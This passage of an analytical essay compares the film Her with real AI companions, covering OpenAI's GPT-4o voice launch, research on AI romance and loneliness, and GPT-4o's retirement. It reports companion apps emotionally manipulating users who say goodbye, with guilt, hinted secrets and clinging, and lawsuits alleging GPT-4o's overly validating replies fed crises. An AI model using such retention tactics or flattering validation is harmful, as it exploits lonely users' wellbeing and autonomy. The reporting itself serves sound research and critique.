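Brian Barrett criticised Altman's post in Wired on grounds unrelated to Johansson's voice, asking "our tech overlords" to watch *Her* to the end. He pointed out that Theodore puts off simple human acts because of "an enabling AI", and writes to his ex-wife and watches the sunrise with his neighbour only after Samantha leaves. Artnet News' *Big Tech Is Using Art as a Dystopian Honeypot* agreed with Barrett but conceded that the film isn't really dystopian, and suggested that this is why Altman likes to invoke it.

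The plot supports Barrett only in part. Theodore was avoiding his divorce papers before he bought Samantha, and he meets Catherine to sign them while he and Samantha are together. Samantha also talks him into the blind date. Film Stories has better evidence in the scenes where Theodore is in public and everyone around him is muttering into an earpiece without looking at anyone else. Those scenes suggest that something has gone wrong with the whole city, however kind Samantha is to Theodore. Film Stories also says that Altman sees the film as an advertisement for a product that spares its users from dealing with other people, but that goes further than anything he said to Benioff, when he talked about the interface and about having an agent that tries to help.

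Siegler dismissed this criticism in *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*. He argued that films are not documentaries, and that engineers can take an idea from one without learning a lesson from its plot. Apple's Vision Pro headset plays 3D home videos much like the ones in *Minority Report*, where Tom Cruise's character watches recordings of his abducted son, and Siegler saw no reason for Apple to worry about the rest of that story. He read the end of *Her* as Jonze's apology to Sofia Coppola rather than a lesson about AI.

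Siegler is right that admiring an interface doesn't commit anyone to the plot, and Socher's answer to Fortune shows that somebody in the industry can watch to the end and like the film more for it. But the comparison with *Minority Report* is unfair, because the home videos in that film have nothing to do with the boy's abduction, while Samantha's voice is a large part of why Theodore falls in love with her. A developer who copies her warmth and her habit of laughing at Theodore's jokes is copying part of what causes the trouble.

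OpenAI seems to have understood this. Jang told the Washington Post that if a user asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, she wanted it to set clear boundaries but let them down gently. A film director whom OpenAI had hired to work on the personality helped write a reply for such requests, in which ChatGPT would call itself "a cheerleader not a participant" in matters of love. That is a sensible answer for users who ask, but Theodore never asked Samantha to be his girlfriend, and their romance grew out of conversations about other things.

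### How far the film shaped the products

The Conversation uses the phrase "sci-fi feedback loop" for the way fiction and technology influence each other, and *Her* is a good example. An early chatbot gave Jonze the idea for the film, and the article says there is "little doubt" that the film then influenced the makers of a later one. Its evidence is Altman's post and a promotional video in which GPT-4o encourages a man before a job interview, as an AI girlfriend might. But both appeared after OpenAI had built the product, so they show only that the company welcomed the comparison.

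The same article has stronger evidence of influence for other works. While developing the Oculus virtual reality headset, its makers gave employees copies of the novel *Ready Player One*, and the designer of the Palm Pilot's operating system said the bridge of the Enterprise in *Star Trek* influenced his interface. For *Her*, the closest evidence is Altman's remark that it "inspired us", but he didn't say what it inspired. Gizmodo reported that an OpenAI employee working on audio had a picture from the film in their online profile, which suggests the employee liked the film but not much more.

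Much of this would have happened without the film. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, two years before *Her* came out. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o Isn’t ‘Her,’ It’s ‘Metropolis’* objected to the alarm over GPT-4o because people had been in devoted relationships with AI companions for years. The film may have contributed to the development of some of those companions. Socher told Fortune that the bond it shows between a human and an AI was one reason he invested in Replika, which makes an AI companion, and in the AI company Hugging Face. That is the clearest case of the film's influence here, and it does not involve Altman.

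The film probably influenced the manner of OpenAI's voice assistant more than the decision to give it a voice. Any company with a good language model would have wanted it to speak eventually, but nothing in the technology required it to flirt. The film gave Altman a quick way to tell the public what OpenAI had made, but the comparison also caused him trouble, because anyone who knew the film knew that Scarlett Johansson had voiced its AI.

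## Do real AI companions resemble Samantha?

Some people now love an AI much as Theodore does. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) begins with *Her* and remarks that its plot once seemed like it would never happen. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Each interview lasted about an hour, and most participants also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants said that the relationship had made them happier, eased their mental health symptoms and taught them social skills. A quarter of them suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

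Chinese-speaking users describe the same kind of attachment. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) interviewed 23 people for *'My Dataset of Love'*, 12 of whom had an AI partner. One of the 12, a married woman, said of her AI partner, "I believe he has a soul," and said that compared with her husband, he was her soulmate. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded over 62 hours of interviews with 30 people in AI romances for *The AI Amplifier Effect* and found that they experienced the bond as authentic.

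All three studies recruited from online communities where AI romance is popular, so they show that such love exists but not how common it is. A much larger trial suggests that people outside these enthusiast circles also form milder attachments. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population, and had them talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. At the end, they could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which suggests that the goodbyes were more than politeness.

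Jonze doesn't think his film has come true. Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* reported his remarks at a technology conference in New York in June 2026. He said today's AI resembles Samantha only "on the surface" and called AIs that pretend to be human "manipulative". He said AI is still just "an incredible system of pattern recognition", whereas he had wanted the audience to feel that Samantha had autonomy. He had made a similar complaint about the chatbot that inspired the film.

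Quartz made a commercial version of the case in 2025, arguing that we don't have Samantha because "no company would build her this way". A companion that lets its user go gracefully, and cares more about their wellbeing than their screen time, misses out on revenue.

The interview studies describe people in love with AI companions, while Jonze and Quartz describe the companions themselves, so both sides could be right. A person can feel what Theodore feels even if the companion is quite unlike Samantha.

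### Could the love be mutual?

Samantha worries early on that her feelings might be "just programming", but the film soon stops treating this as a serious possibility. She develops wants that nobody gave her and acts on them. Nobody can be so sure that ChatGPT has feelings. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, a chapter on whether the law should recognise marriages to AI, Cheong (2026) writes that it is philosophically and empirically unresolved whether AI systems can experience anything.

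Some philosophers doubt that even Samantha could love Theodore. *But why Her?*, by Ramirez, Clark and Gupta, gives several reasons. Romantic love may require a body that one can desire. It is also usually reciprocal, so the beloved must have feelings about us too, and many theorists think that emotions depend on having a body. If they are right, Samantha might say that she loves Theodore without being able to feel it. The paper also discusses Jollimore's doubt about Samantha's 641 other romances.

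On the other side, they cite the philosopher Neil McArthur, who thinks people can and should love AI. He argues that it could give people a wider range of intimate experiences and help some overcome a fear of human partners.

The argument about bodies seems stronger against real companions than against Samantha. Jonze can write a bodiless character who has feelings, which makes the theory false in his story. Real companions also have no bodies, but a script can't settle whether they have feelings. McArthur's argument doesn't help with this, because none of the benefits he lists requires the AI to love anyone back. If practising on a chatbot helps someone get over a fear of intimacy, it does so whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

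People with AI partners often think that the AI has a mind. Wang and colleagues found them more inclined than ordinary users to believe that AI thinks independently. One woman had built her own companion, Zero. When he would no longer run on her old computer, even though the code had no errors, she said that he had committed suicide.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a reason to be careful with such impressions. The researchers made a language model more or less friendly by directly adjusting its internal activity. At the warmest settings, it produced jokes, expressions of emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own. People were randomly assigned to different settings. After a month, those with the warmer versions rated AI in general 11 points higher out of 100 on how conscious it seems than those with the colder versions did. Their belief that it really is conscious was also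 5 points stronger.

The model was the same throughout and only its manner differed, so a companion's manner can persuade people that it has an inner life, whether or not it does. Theodore has no better evidence than they do, since he has only a voice to judge by.

Today's companions also lack Samantha's memory. Half of the 12 people with AI partners in Wang and colleagues' study said their partners forgot things. One woman's companion lost track of when things had happened and kept asking whether the food had been good that day, until she got used to telling it about her meals. Cheong explains that most systems store memories outside the model as notes, which the software looks up and feeds back in. The companion can therefore seem to remember a shared past without having been changed by it, whereas Samantha changes so much that she outgrows Theodore.

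### Whose interests does the companion serve?

Samantha starts out working for Theodore but increasingly acts for herself, and the company that sold her plays almost no part after the sale. In *A Man And His Machine, Finding Out What Love Is*, an NPR review carried by KQED, the critic David Edelstein called *Her* the best film of the year by far, but admitted that on first viewing he was disappointed that Jonze hadn't explored how the company would track its users' buying habits. He concluded that Jonze was a romantic and not a satirist.

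*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 trials per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at a secret or a selfie. In others, it claimed to exist solely for the user, or described itself grabbing the user by the arm.

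| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it is about 31%.

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which Jessie either wished them well or tried one of the tactics. On average, people who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those whom Jessie told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Every tactic kept people longer. Some stayed out of curiosity, others out of anger and many out of politeness, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. After Jessie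 pleaded with one participant to stay, they reassured it, "You have been more than enough".

These findings partly support Quartz, which cited the study. But in a further experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and complain about it to others. Chai shows advertisements and sells extras, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, yet it tried to stop users from leaving far less often. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did. So developers can build a companion that responds to a goodbye as Samantha would. But Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time, so it doesn't prove that such a companion would be profitable.

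The study also doesn't show that anyone designed the clinging on purpose. Developers typically train models on what people like in short conversations, and a company could make a product needy without intending to by giving people what they seem to want at first. Kirk and colleagues found that friendliness has its greatest advantage in the first conversation. People in their trial initially rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. They also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones did more to build a relationship with the user.

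Some users want a partner who is less independent than Samantha. Three of Wang and colleagues' interviewees enjoyed being in charge and said things like "I am always right". Catherine's complaint about Theodore is rather unfair to Samantha, who argues with him, but it would be reasonable if his partner's job were to please him. Other interviewees came to want a more equal relationship, and one consulted her companion before moving their conversations to another platform.

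### Companions and other people

Samantha encourages Theodore to go on a blind date, and after Samantha leaves, the film ends with him beside Amy. Some real users describe a similar push towards other people. A woman called Mimi told TechRadar that Nova, the companion she made with GPT-4o, helped her reconnect with people in her daily life. The young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study gave a more mixed account. Some became better at communicating and clearer about what they wanted from a human partner, but participants also said the AI relationship felt like a drug they could not quit and left them less interested in dating people.

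Trials can help separate a companion's effects from the traits of the people who seek one out. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known one. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

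On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season might explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice chatbot were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. This is a point in favour of a voice companion like Samantha, though the advantage faded with heavier use.

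The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they saw less of other people. This result is the most often quoted against AI companions, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked for longer. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, far less than Theodore spends with Samantha, whom he takes along on a picnic.

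The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a 2026 trial at the university in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with an AI friend named Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

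Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return it when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks this may be what is missing, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". If she is right, the lack of reciprocity that worries philosophers is also a practical problem, because being needed may help a lonely person more than being loved does.

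The comparison may have been a little unfair to Sam. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Sam did improve students' moods more than journaling did. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, noted that students have plenty of people around them, and that companions might help isolated people more, such as the elderly.

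Other results are more favorable to companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely after every daily session for a week. According to the review, the sessions relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. The review also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing.

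These findings are mostly consistent if a companion can cheer people up for an evening but isn't very good at making them less lonely over a month. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier versions of their AI lifted people's mood more than colder versions did right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the weeks. By the end, the friendlier versions had done no more for loneliness or general wellbeing.

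Giving up AI assistants seems to reduce loneliness slightly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more people in person, and some asked relatives for practical help, such as a recipe. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. This is a bit like the end of *Her*, when Theodore goes to see his friend Amy after Samantha leaves. But the effect on loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and most participants had been using ChatGPT for work and practical questions rather than romance.

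For people who do use AI for company, the long-term evidence is only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed closely involved with their companions spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. This could be because companions crowd out friends, or because people turn to companions when their friendships are going badly.

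Pang and colleagues suggest that an AI partner amplifies the user's existing emotional state, which would explain why some people flourish and others get worse. The idea is plausible, but nearly any result would fit it unless someone can predict who will benefit.

### How it ends

Theodore's romance breaks down when he learns that Samantha loves 641 other people. Among the 12 people with AI partners in Wang and colleagues' study, the human more often had several lovers. Five had been involved with more than one AI, and three had dated an AI and a person at the same time. Four said that their AI boyfriends were extremely jealous. One of them liked to tell hers about real men who interested her, because his jealousy added "a flirtatious tension".

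The people most attached to their companions worried more about losing them altogether, as GPT-4o users did on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), had found GPT-4o "like a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. Another user wrote, in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman brought GPT-4o back within days for paying customers.

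The reprieve lasted six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT at 641 days.

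A tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000, while TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) put it at 800,000. TechRadar's figure is probably too high, because the article applied a daily share to ChatGPT's weekly users. But the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity if OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, since most of them don't pay and couldn't have chosen it.

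OpenAI had reasons to want GPT-4o gone beyond those in its announcement, which doesn't mention safety. Wu notes that the company had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. According to Cheong, it was also facing eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly validating replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. If those claims are true, the warmth that people mourned also made the model dangerous to some users.

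Users petitioned OpenAI in open letters, organised protests and posted under the hashtag #keep4o, from which Wu collected 61,846 posts. People also sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. Mimi told TechRadar that Nova had saved her life, and that a newer model's personality felt completely different. She was also angry with OpenAI's staff, one of whom had shared a joke invitation to GPT-4o's funeral. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend.

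The grief of GPT-4o's users resembles Theodore's, but they lost their companions in a very different way. Samantha decides to leave and tells Theodore herself. OpenAI made the decision for GPT-4o, although it did have the model write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. GPT-4o's users could also lobby the company, successfully the first time, whereas Theodore has nobody to complain to.

Cheong argues that a relationship that depends on a company's policy and continued payments is "a subscription". What happened in August 2025 supports this, since only paying users got GPT-4o back. Even in February, OpenAI left the model available to software developers, and some users tried to rebuild their companions that way, though Mimi didn't think it would work for Nova.
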